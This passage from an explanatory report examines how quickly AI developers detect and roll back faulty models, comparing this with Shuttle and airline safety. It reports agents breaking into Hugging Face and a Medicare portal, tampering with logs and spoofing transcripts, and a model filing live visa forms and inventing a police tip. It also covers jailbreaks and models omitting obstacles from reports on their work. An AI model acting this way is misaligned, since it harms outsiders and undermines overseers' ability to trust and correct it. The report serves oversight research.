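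OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long".

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

### The visa forms and the false police tip

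Anthropic disclosed a less sophisticated failure in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in practice forms but submitted 20 US visa applications on the State Department's live website. Officials processed none of them, and the model did not hack any department system, according to Portfolio's *Vízumokat igényelt és gyilkossági ügyet kreált az AI, azonnal közbelép a Trump-adminisztráció* (2026).

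News outlets disagree about when an Anthropic model submitted 20 US visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 to August 2026. If the later date is right, the model submitted those 19 after Anthropic had started looking for incidents of this kind.

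In another test, on 18 July, a Claude model found a website where people could submit information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the message before it reached the detectives. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

In both cases, the model seems to have treated a real website as part of an exercise. Anthropic found a similar problem when it examined the cyber incidents it had disclosed over the summer, and wrote in a later assessment that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Even a normally careful model with this fault might do something that cannot be undone, because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

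### How long detection took

The table compares the delay before each developer found out with the further delay before it told the organization affected.

| Incident | From act to discovery | From discovery to notice | From act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Same day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days | 84 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
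| Visa form of May 2026 | Not known | Not known | 4 to 5 months |
| Other 19 visa forms | Not known | Not known | 13 to 14 months if filed in August 2025, or 5 to 10 weeks if filed in August 2026 |

Developers can usually switch a model off much faster than this. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about 24 hours. In the Medicare case, it took OpenAI about 54 days just to discover what the agent had done. A faster rollback would not have helped the portal, because the damage was done before OpenAI knew about it. At best, it would have prevented the same model from doing something similar elsewhere.

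AI agents can do a lot during such a delay. The blogger Philipp Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account of the attack and gets 17,613 actions by the agents. Hugging Face dates the first action it recovered to 9 July and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so they averaged roughly 3,500 actions a day. At that rate, they would take one or two actions in the 35 seconds a stop command needs, and thousands during a 24-hour rollback.

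The delay between discovering an incident and telling the organization affected has other causes. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but took a month to tell Australia. After the visa forms came to light, a new White House task force demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately. Telling the affected organization promptly can limit the harm, because it may be the only one able to change its passwords or cancel a false application.

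Slow discovery can also prevent a company from finding everyone affected. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. If a company keeps conversations for only 30 days and discovers a fault after 54, it can no longer read the conversations from the first 24 days or tell who received a bad answer in them. OpenAI and Anthropic could examine the Medicare case and the police tip because they had kept the transcripts of their own tests.

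Some incidents may remain undiscovered. In July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In September, it added a fourth case, from January, that its earlier scan of transcripts for such incidents had missed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

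### Copies that the company doesn't control

A company can send users back to an older model only if it runs the model for them. Once it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the version the company wants to withdraw. The company can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but an attacker who finds the old one more useful has no reason to do so.

A model's weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. After that, Meta could not have removed the model from use by rolling it back.

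Open weights also limit repairs short of withdrawal. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the filters around the model. Training a safeguard into the model may help for a while, but the same person can train the model further, which might remove the safeguard.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved its copies of the research model to restricted storage and removed those it found elsewhere. It could do this because the copies were on its own systems, but even there it overlooked one at first.

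Openly released weights have an advantage when withdrawing a model is a mistake. A hospital that depends on the model can keep using it, and outside researchers can keep testing the old version against newer ones. However, the developer can no longer correct every copy.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from every customer three days later because of a government order, which it thought was a mistake. It restored the model on 1 July with a new safeguard. These circumstances make the withdrawal a weaker example of a fast, successful rollback than it first appears.

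Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the model's cyber safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. That evening it announced it was removing both models for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

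The episode shows that a company can decide to withdraw a leading model from all its customers within about seven hours of being told to. It also shows that the more selective corrections O'Brien and colleagues recommend need preparation, since Anthropic could have cut off fewer people if it had had a way to check nationality.

Taking Claude Fable 5 offline is weaker evidence that a rollback can prevent harm. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a harmful result from the technique, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among those models. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have used one of them while Fable 5 was offline.

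Anthropic brought the model back unchanged, but with a new filter that detects the reported technique and sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company says the filter works in more than 99 percent of tests. Anthropic could have added the filter without shutting the model down, although the government might not have agreed to wait.

The withdrawal was also unusually easy because Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers could have reorganized their work around it, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

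### When people depend on a model

A system becomes much harder to remove the longer people have used it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the same announcement gave the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The government wanted to stop using the system and could give orders to its own staff. When a developer withdraws a faulty model, some of its customers may need just as long to phase it out, even though they didn't choose to stop using it.

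Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself harm customers who rely on it. A company then has to weigh the danger of leaving a faulty model in place against that of interrupting their work. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more work is likely to rely on the model.

Ordinary users may resist too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained, some because they had become attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI now plans to retire GPT-5.6 in December, despite the complaints Blake reported about its replacement, GPT-6.2.

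OpenAI was replacing old models in these cases, not removing dangerous ones, and might have kept them offline if it had found a serious fault. But complaints don't show whether a model is good for the people who want to keep it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair their relationships. A company that withdrew a model for flattering people would probably hear most from users who enjoyed the flattery.

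A safety argument also supports the complaints about GPT-5.6's retirement. If OpenAI found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 after December, it would have one fewer familiar version to give ChatGPT users. A retired version can still serve as a fallback if OpenAI keeps it running outside ChatGPT, as it did with GPT-4o. But OpenAI still has to check that the old version is safe under current conditions.

### The case for optimism

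Optimists can point out that most faults so far have been reversible and done limited harm. No official processed the visa forms, no detective received the false tip, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the effect of the Medicare incident "relatively minor". Even the Hugging Face attack, by far the most serious of these cases, did not affect OpenAI's customer data or disrupt its products. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

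The companies also changed their procedures afterwards. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls. Customers may therefore face less danger than these incidents suggest.

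This is a reasonable argument against treating every incident as a disaster, but it gives rollbacks too much credit. The harm stayed small because a spam filter stopped the false tip and Hugging Face itself contained the attack, not because the developer quickly restored an older model. Other organizations won't always have good defences. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

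The known cases may also make the harm look more limited than it is. People are likely to notice a crashed service or a flood of complaints, but they may never connect a stolen file or a bad personal decision to an AI model.

### Whether detection comes in time

A rollback can prevent permanent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide and switch off < time until the harm becomes permanent

OpenAI took 25 days to fix its mistake with the Extended setting, but most of the affected answers probably did no lasting damage. At Hugging Face, the agents had copied private code by 13 July, within three days of entering its production systems. OpenAI needed nine days to connect them to the attack, so even an instant shutdown at that point would have been too late to prevent the copying.

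Columbia's managers also had some time, because the shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days after the foam struck its wing. But like OpenAI in July, they didn't recognize the danger while they could still act.

A company can meet the condition by noticing problems sooner. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company later ran it on some of the Hugging Face transcripts. OpenAI already used this reviewer in its products but not in the tests. If it had used the reviewer there and staff had acted on the warnings, they might have stopped the agents before the break-in.

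Alternatively, the company can delay the point at which harm becomes permanent, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes data, publishes a file or submits a form to a government. This would make the agent slower and less useful, but it would help guard even against faults that nobody had predicted.

More capable agents may make the condition harder to meet, since they can do more before anyone reacts and may be better at hiding it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Whether it is the last depends on whether developers detect the next serious failure before its effects become irreversible.

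## Is commercial aviation a better comparison than the shuttle?

An airline can't undo a crash, yet passenger flying has become extremely safe. Unlike NASA, airlines resemble AI companies in that they repeat the same operation millions of times a year and record data on nearly all of it. If frequent feedback exposes problems while they are small, there should be evidence of it in aviation.

### The safety record

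The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025 and 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. The shuttle had one for every 68 flights, so a shuttle flight was roughly 80,000 times as likely to end in a fatal accident as an airline flight in 2021–2025.

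The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counts accidents differently from IATA. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 85 accidents for 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before. IATA's count now includes less serious accidents than it used to, because one of its thresholds is $1 million of damage and IATA hasn't raised this for inflation since 2005. This is the reverse of standards drift, because it makes the recent record look worse than it would have under the original standard.

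Even with 38.7 million flights a year, fatal accidents are too rare for one year's count to be a reliable measure of risk. With an average of six fatal accidents a year, airlines would have eight or more in about one year in four by chance alone. A single crash can also account for most of a year's deaths. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ICAO's fatal accident rate fell by more than half in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one Air India crash killed 260 people. Airlines therefore have to learn mostly from events in which nobody dies.

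### Who has to act on a warning

The United States built much of its system for doing this after crashes. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how public grief over a football coach's death in 1931 led the government to start publishing accident reports. A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people and led to the creation of the regulator now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A warning can now pass through several organizations, with different duties:

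1. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes their names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. NASA can pass on a warning but can't order anyone to act.
2. Airlines analyse recordings from ordinary flights. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* gives the example of an analyst noticing that landings at some runway have become too fast or badly aligned. An airline has to manage the hazards it finds and tell anyone else who could reduce them.
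3. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It is independent of the FAA. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't impose them.
4. The FAA decides whether to require a repair, through an order called an airworthiness directive, or to ground every aircraft of a type.
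5. Airlines have to comply before they fly the affected aircraft again.

The system depends heavily on the FAA, because the people who report and investigate problems can't compel a repair. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes straying into restricted airspace after another radio call blocked the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing bad happened, and the pilot reported it to ASRS. But petitioners had already asked the FAA in 1984 to require radios that prevent blocked messages. The FAA wrote technical standards instead, and only one manufacturer got approval for equipment that stops two people's transmissions from blocking each other, according to NTSB chair Homendy (2026) in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

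Governments also complete fewer accident investigations than aviation's reputation suggests. IATA found that they had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports that international rules required from 2019 to 2023. Africa completed the smallest share, 19 percent, and had the highest accident rate in 2025. But among the other regions, those that completed more reports generally had more accidents. Investigations may still help, since airlines can learn from reports written elsewhere, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much of aviation's safety is due to them.

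### A fixed design and a changing one

The main weakness of the comparison is that airliners change much more slowly than AI models. To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of airliner has fewer than one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, a regulator would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. A type that made a tenth of the world's flights would take more than four years to reach that number, but the aircraft would barely change in that time.

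At 500 million conversations a week, ChatGPT would have 17 million conversations in less than six hours. An airline knows within hours whether a flight has crashed, but an AI company may have replaced the model before learning how those conversations turned out.

A stable design also makes repairs last. When engineers find a crack in one airliner's wing, they can check the same place on every aircraft of that type and replace the part. A developer that trains a fault out of one AI model can't point to the same part in the next model, so it has to test whether the fault has returned.

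| | Shuttle | Airliner | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of operations** | 135 flights in thirty years | 38.7 million flights in 2025, across all types | About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 |
| **Rate of design change** | Changes between flights, with the largest after accidents | A type flies for decades, and the regulator has to approve major changes | New versions every few weeks or months, and new instructions or settings within hours |
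| **Harm per failure** | Seven deaths in each accident | Up to several hundred deaths | Usually slight, but agents can harm outsiders and nobody knows the upper limit |
| **Who investigates** | NASA reviewed anomalies, and outside boards examined the two accidents | A permanent independent agency | The developer, sometimes with outsiders it invites |

ChatGPT is more like an airliner than the shuttle in how many times people use it, but the way OpenAI investigates its failures is closer to how NASA investigated shuttle problems between accidents.

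### The close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the airport's runways. Even a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet, and this one was flying at about 278 feet.

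In its preliminary findings, the NTSB counted 15,214 encounters near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the two aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025). *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that some early estimates conflicted with later ones. But the main count seems to have held up, because the final figure of 390 encounters a month gives almost the same total.

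Most of these encounters were probably not near misses. Controllers at the airport often used visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, so two aircraft could be quite close without breaking a rule. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", which made the numbers hard to interpret.

The 15,214 encounters without a collision were also weaker evidence of safety than a manager might have thought. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only a risk above about 1 in 5,000 per encounter. At 390 encounters a month, that risk would still mean a collision about every 13 months. The evidence amounts to 39 months without a collision, and it would be about as strong if there had been only 15 encounters in that time. An AI company has the same problem if it cites a billion safe conversations as evidence that it won't cause a disaster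 next year.

Other warnings were clearer. Pilots and controllers reported more than 18 close calls a year near the airport. About 15 times a month, pilots received an onboard collision-avoidance alert to climb or descend. Price reports that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 flew above the height limit at least once.

No organization put all this together and acted on it:

| Organization | What it knew or could have known | What went wrong |
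|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic managers | They had most of the position data and many of the reports | Reviewers classified none of 874 automated reports as near midair collisions, because they looked mainly for broken rules |
| Controllers in the tower | They had identified the dangerous area | They couldn't move the route themselves, and their managers didn't adopt their proposals |
| PSA Airlines, which flew the jet | It had its pilots' reports and some collision-avoidance data | It couldn't see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came |
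| US Army | It could have monitored its helicopters' flight data | It had no programme for doing so, and its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions |

Some controllers first proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 after a near collision in the same area in 2013. They later asked the FAA to mark dangerous areas on helicopter charts as "hotspots". The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The agency was also supposed to review the charts every year, but couldn't produce any record of doing so.

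Information helped when it reached someone who could use it. Most helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft were setting off airliners' collision-avoidance systems. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

### How the controllers' standards drifted

The NTSB concluded that long reliance on visual separation had caused a "drift in operating practices". This drift closely resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Controllers had repeatedly seen pilots avoid each other, so they came to expect it, even when a pilot might be looking at the wrong aircraft. A former manager described a habit of "making it work" as traffic increased.

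In 2023 the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they gave one controller both the helicopters and the other local traffic. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were available to separate them. About 90 seconds before the crash, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. Homendy thinks dropping the record made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. The record had been useful even if nobody read it later, because supervisors had to give a reason for combining the jobs.

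An automatic alarm warned the controller, but such alarms had become routine. Investigators heard them during 18 of the tower's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Research cited by Homendy estimates that 81 to 87 percent of these alarms are nuisance alarms.

The controllers had identified the danger before the collision, so hindsight doesn't explain the rejected proposals. Hindsight does make warnings in the FAA's data look clearer than they were, because the agency collects so much that investigators can probably find some that pointed to any accident. But the FAA could evidently act quickly once people had died, since it removed that part of the route from its charts 44 days after the collision.

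### The estimate between the two 737 MAX crashes

The FAA had an estimate of the danger posed by the 737 MAX and the authority to act on it. Barkett and colleagues trace the problem to Boeing's decision to fit larger engines to an old design instead of developing a new aircraft to compete with Airbus. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing meant MCAS for rare, steep angles, but later gave it more power while letting it rely on a single sensor. Someone judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA.

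A faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet on 29 October 2018, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions. In December, it estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, 135 days after the Lion Air crash and after many other countries had already grounded it.

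A rough calculation shows how the estimate could have seemed tolerable. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each made 2,000 flights a year for 30 to 45 years, the estimated 15 crashes would mean one in every 19 to 29 million flights, well below the overall rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying between the two crashes, so on these assumptions the chance of another crash in that period was about 1 percent.

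Since another crash did happen, the FAA was either very unlucky or had greatly underestimated the risk. The second seems more likely, because the MAX had already crashed once after probably only a few hundred thousand flights. The FAA needed to decide in advance how high a risk estimate would ground the aircraft, and to check whether its estimate was consistent with the first crash.

The MAX also shows that aviation's safety evidence may not carry over when a design changes. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but the older versions didn't have MCAS, so their safe flights couldn't show whether MCAS was safe. New generations of AI models raise the same problem.

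### A rocket that flies often

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has a rocket's risks but flies on a schedule closer to an airline's. SpaceX launched it more than 130 times in 2024, nearly as many flights as the shuttle made in thirty years. That July, after more than 300 successful launches in a row, an upper stage leaked liquid oxygen and failed to put its internet satellites into the right orbit. The FAA required an investigation, and the rocket stayed on the ground for about two weeks. SpaceX traced the leak to a cracked line attached to a sensor and removed the line.

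The FAA required two more investigations that year, after a booster toppled on landing and an upper stage fell outside its planned area. Neither event hurt anyone. SpaceX couldn't decide by itself that these events were acceptable, whereas NASA's own managers had declined to classify the foam strike of October 2002 as an In-Flight Anomaly. Frequent flights therefore don't have to loosen standards if somebody outside the company can stop them. Stopping was also easier because no crew had died and SpaceX could resume quickly.

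NASA had asked SpaceX to fly the same frozen design seven times before carrying astronauts. Seven successes rule out only failure rates above about 35 percent, so the flights alone were weak evidence of reliability. But the freeze ensured that NASA's tests and calculations applied to the rocket its astronauts would use.

### What AI companies could copy

When Robinson left OpenAI, he called for AI companies to run like busy airports, with layers of safeguards. Such safeguards don't require a stable design, because a closed test environment, a monitor and human approval can all limit the damage from a fault nobody has seen before.

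However, the busy airport near Washington had several layers of protection, and all of them failed. The helicopter was above its height limit. Its crew missed the words "pass behind that" because someone aboard had briefly pressed a microphone button. The jet's collision-avoidance system doesn't give commands to climb that close to the ground, where they would often be false alarms.

Layers of safeguards work best if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each independently miss 1 in 10 dangerous acts, together they miss 1 in 1,000. But if all three rely on a model's written reasoning, a model that stops writing its reasoning down could get past all of them. OpenAI's experience with Astra makes this a practical concern.

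Robinson's proposal also leaves open who would have authority to stop a launch. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* relays a report that in August OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. OpenAI said other teams had taken over the work. Dividing the work among teams could bring safety expertise closer to each product, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible for combining the warnings, as happened near Washington.

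Barkett and colleagues propose an independent investigator like the NTSB, which publishes its findings in full, and anonymous no-fault reporting like ASRS. They would also require companies to answer safety objections in writing and send them to people outside the chain of managers who want to ship the product. Such a rule could have helped the Washington controllers, who recalled that senior managers gave them no explanation for leaving Route 4 where it was.

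Protected reporting can work while a design changes, because many reports concern confusing instructions, missing safeguards or pressure from managers. A report about an AI system would have to identify the exact model version, system prompt and tools, or investigators might test the wrong setup. Employees of AI companies may also need a different kind of protection. Airline pilots mainly fear losing their licences, but a regulator's promise to waive penalties wouldn't help an employee who fears being fired or sued.

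An investigator needs preserved evidence more than a stable design. The NTSB took about a year to complete its report on the collision, which is nearly 400 pages long according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. An AI company might release several models in that time, but most of the report's lessons about data sharing and ignored objections would apply even if the airlines had replaced every aircraft. Someone investigating an AI failure could run a saved copy of the model thousands of times, an advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat a crash. But they would need legal power to get that copy. Homendy says even the FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had requested.

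Tracking trends requires stable definitions. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB asks the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. AI companies could agree on what counts as an agent exceeding its permission and count these events across model versions. If a company changed the definition with each new model, nobody could tell whether its models were improving. Someone would also have to act when the count reached a level chosen in advance. Airlines improved after near misses mainly when they already recognized the type of event as dangerous, and a shared definition could help AI companies do the same.

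Mandatory repairs are the hardest part to copy, because an airworthiness directive usually names a type of aircraft and often a particular component. If a regulator ordered a company to fix one version of a model, users might have moved to another before the deadline. The regulator could instead require every later version to pass a test for the same fault, but developers might then train their models to pass that test without removing the fault in other situations. The regulator would have to keep some of its test cases secret and replace them regularly.

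Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, that the nuclear industry's self-regulation is the better model. In hisview, AI companies are hostages of one another, since one company's recklessness can push the others to follow and a disaster could discredit them all. This gives them a reason to inspect each other. But a company may still gain from launching early if its rivals share the blame when something goes wrong, so self-regulation would need a penalty for refusing to comply.

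AI companies could also follow aviation more closely by changing some products less often. A hospital might keep one tested version of a model for a year, with a regulator approving any major change, while ordinary chatbot users got updates every few weeks. The hospital would then accumulate evidence about the model it was using. But it would also keep that model's faults for longer, so it would need a way to get urgent repairs without accepting other changes too.

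## How much of a record do frequent updates leave?

An aviation-style investigator of AI failures would need operating logs of what a system did and records of why people accepted it. AI developers keep far better operating logs than NASA did. The pessimists worry that a company that approves a new version every few weeks may write down so little about each decision that nobody can later tell whether its standards have loosened.

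### More logs than NASA ever had

NASA had usable pictures to check for foam loss from only 79 of the 113 shuttle missions through Columbia's last. An AI company can keep a transcript of everything an agent did, including each command, the reply it got and often the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Hugging Face's log of the July 2026 attack covers more than 17,000 actions. NASA could not refly an old mission with a different O-ring, but an AI company can reuse its logs to test different models on the same work. OpenAI did this when it gave two models the same 54,218 old programming tasks.

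These logs have gaps, since companies delete many customers' conversations and agents have faked some of their own transcripts. Even a perfect log wouldn't include the staff's reasoning, so a company might end up with a better record of its agent's reasoning than of its employees'. When a monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The transcripts can show what the agents were doing then, but investigators can learn why the staff weren't worried only if somebody wrote it down or still remembers.

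### What Vaughan could reconstruct

The Rogers Commission collected almost 6,300 documents on Challenger, totaling more than 122,000 pages, and its interviews filled almost 12,000 more. Diane Vaughan worked through much of this archive for her book. She at first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, and NASA's waivers looked like evidence of it. When she read the documents in order, she found that a waiver was a formal procedure within the rules. She could correct her first impression because NASA's staff had usually written down their reasons.

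The archive also revealed some omissions. Thiokol's eighteen pages of analysis had survived, so investigators could see that the company had cut them to a single chart without the temperatures.

Comparing NASA's archive with what an AI company puts on its website would be unfair. Outsiders could read most of NASA's documents only because seven people had died and a presidential commission had demanded them. In 1985 the public knew very little about the O-rings. OpenAI may have detailed notes of its release meetings, and its governance framework requires written reasons for accepting the most severe risks. Its public documents show how much an outsider can check before there is an inquiry, but not how good its internal records are.

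### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the update it made to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. It published an addendum to the model's system card the same day, and Infobae describes the contents in some detail. OpenAI compared the new version with the one it had released on 7 October:

| Measure | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, six measures | Lower on all six | Higher on all six |
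| HealthBench (health questions), adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of a HealthBench answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

All 11 measures of quality in the table got worse, some by more than it first appears. On HealthBench Consensus, the new version fell 6.7 points short of the maximum 100, up about a third from the earlier version's 5. On HealthBench Hard, its score fell by about a sixth.

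Chance probably doesn't explain the results. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's mental health score, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance. If the old version's standard error was similar, a difference of three points or more would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Shorter answers may have lost points for leaving things out, but the main HealthBench score fell even after OpenAI adjusted it for length.

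The benefits are harder to assess. OpenAI wanted the model to be briefer and less flattering, and its health answers became about 12 percent shorter. But Infobae reports that Mixed, a website about AI, complained that OpenAI's announcement included no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery. An outsider can therefore see how much the health scores fell but not how much flattery the update removed. The factual errors appear only in a chart, without figures in the text.

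Infobae also doesn't say whether OpenAI set a limit on how much worse the errors could get, why it accepted the increase, or who approved it. Infobae may have left these details out, or OpenAI may have recorded them privately.

OpenAI may have judged that a few more factual errors would do less damage than flattery, which can harm people who never notice it. It may also have found that most of the extra errors were trivial. Or a manager may have considered the errors tolerable because the August model had made more. The published scores would be the same in all three cases, but only the last would be a sign of standards drift.

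The update also affected some users more than others. Free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who hadn't logged in got the new version as their main model. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only after they had used up their messages with a better model. This may be a sensible way to ration an expensive service, but it matters when deciding how many errors the company should accept, and for whom.

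### How the baseline changes the verdict

OpenAI also compared the new version with GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, which had made more factual errors. The new version was therefore an improvement on the August model, even though it was worse than the 7 October one.

Since OpenAI gave no figures for the errors in its text, suppose that the August model made errors in 10 percent of its answers, the 7 October version in 6 percent and the 29 October version in 8 percent. The error rate on 29 October would then be a fifth lower than in August but a third higher than on 7 October, and the company would have lost half of the improvement it had made since August.

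If the company allows an increase of at most half a percentage point, its choice of baseline decides the outcome:

| Baseline | Highest error rate allowed | Verdict on 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| August model | 10.5% | Approve |
| 7 October version | 6.5% | Reject |
| Every earlier version | 6.5% | Reject |

The moving baseline is the stricter one here because the model had just improved, whereas it was the more lenient one in the earlier example of bio-creep, where quality only declined. Neither baseline is always safer. The danger is that a company will choose its baseline after seeing the results, when it can describe almost any version as better than something. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting both comparisons for Luna, but its report would have been more informative if it had said beforehand which one would decide the release.

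A comparison over a longer period would make the new version look even better. OpenAI reported in August that, on questions about finance, medicine and law, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62 percent fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did. If the October versions improved on that, even the worse of the two is probably much more accurate than the model ChatGPT used before August. This is a guess, because the August figure may come from different questions.

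For the same reason, nobody can safely combine the scores from several system cards into one series. In September, OpenAI updated some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests and corrected its health scores. To compare versions properly, someone has to run all of them on the same test.

### How updates and launches are documented

OpenAI now documents some updates much faster than it used to. On 3 October 2025, it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later, on 27 October. A year later, OpenAI replaced the 7 October version of Luna after only 22 days. If that version's system card had also taken 24 days, it would have appeared two days after most of its users had lost access to that version.

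But the slower addendum was clearer about the benefit. OpenAI compared the new version with the one from 15 August and reported that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65 to 80 percent. Critics of the update therefore had a specific reported benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.

The system cards for updates can cover many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the 7 October versions, has sections on health, factual errors, conversations users had flagged, attempts to get around the safeguards, and whether the models obey restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a major launch in November, includes these kinds of tests and also covers the company's own use of the models and the attacks it is preparing for. It also has a log of changes to the card.

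Even a long card may leave out the reasons for a decision. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary of two declines in the new models. They had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The summary gives neither a remedy for this second decline nor a reason for accepting it.

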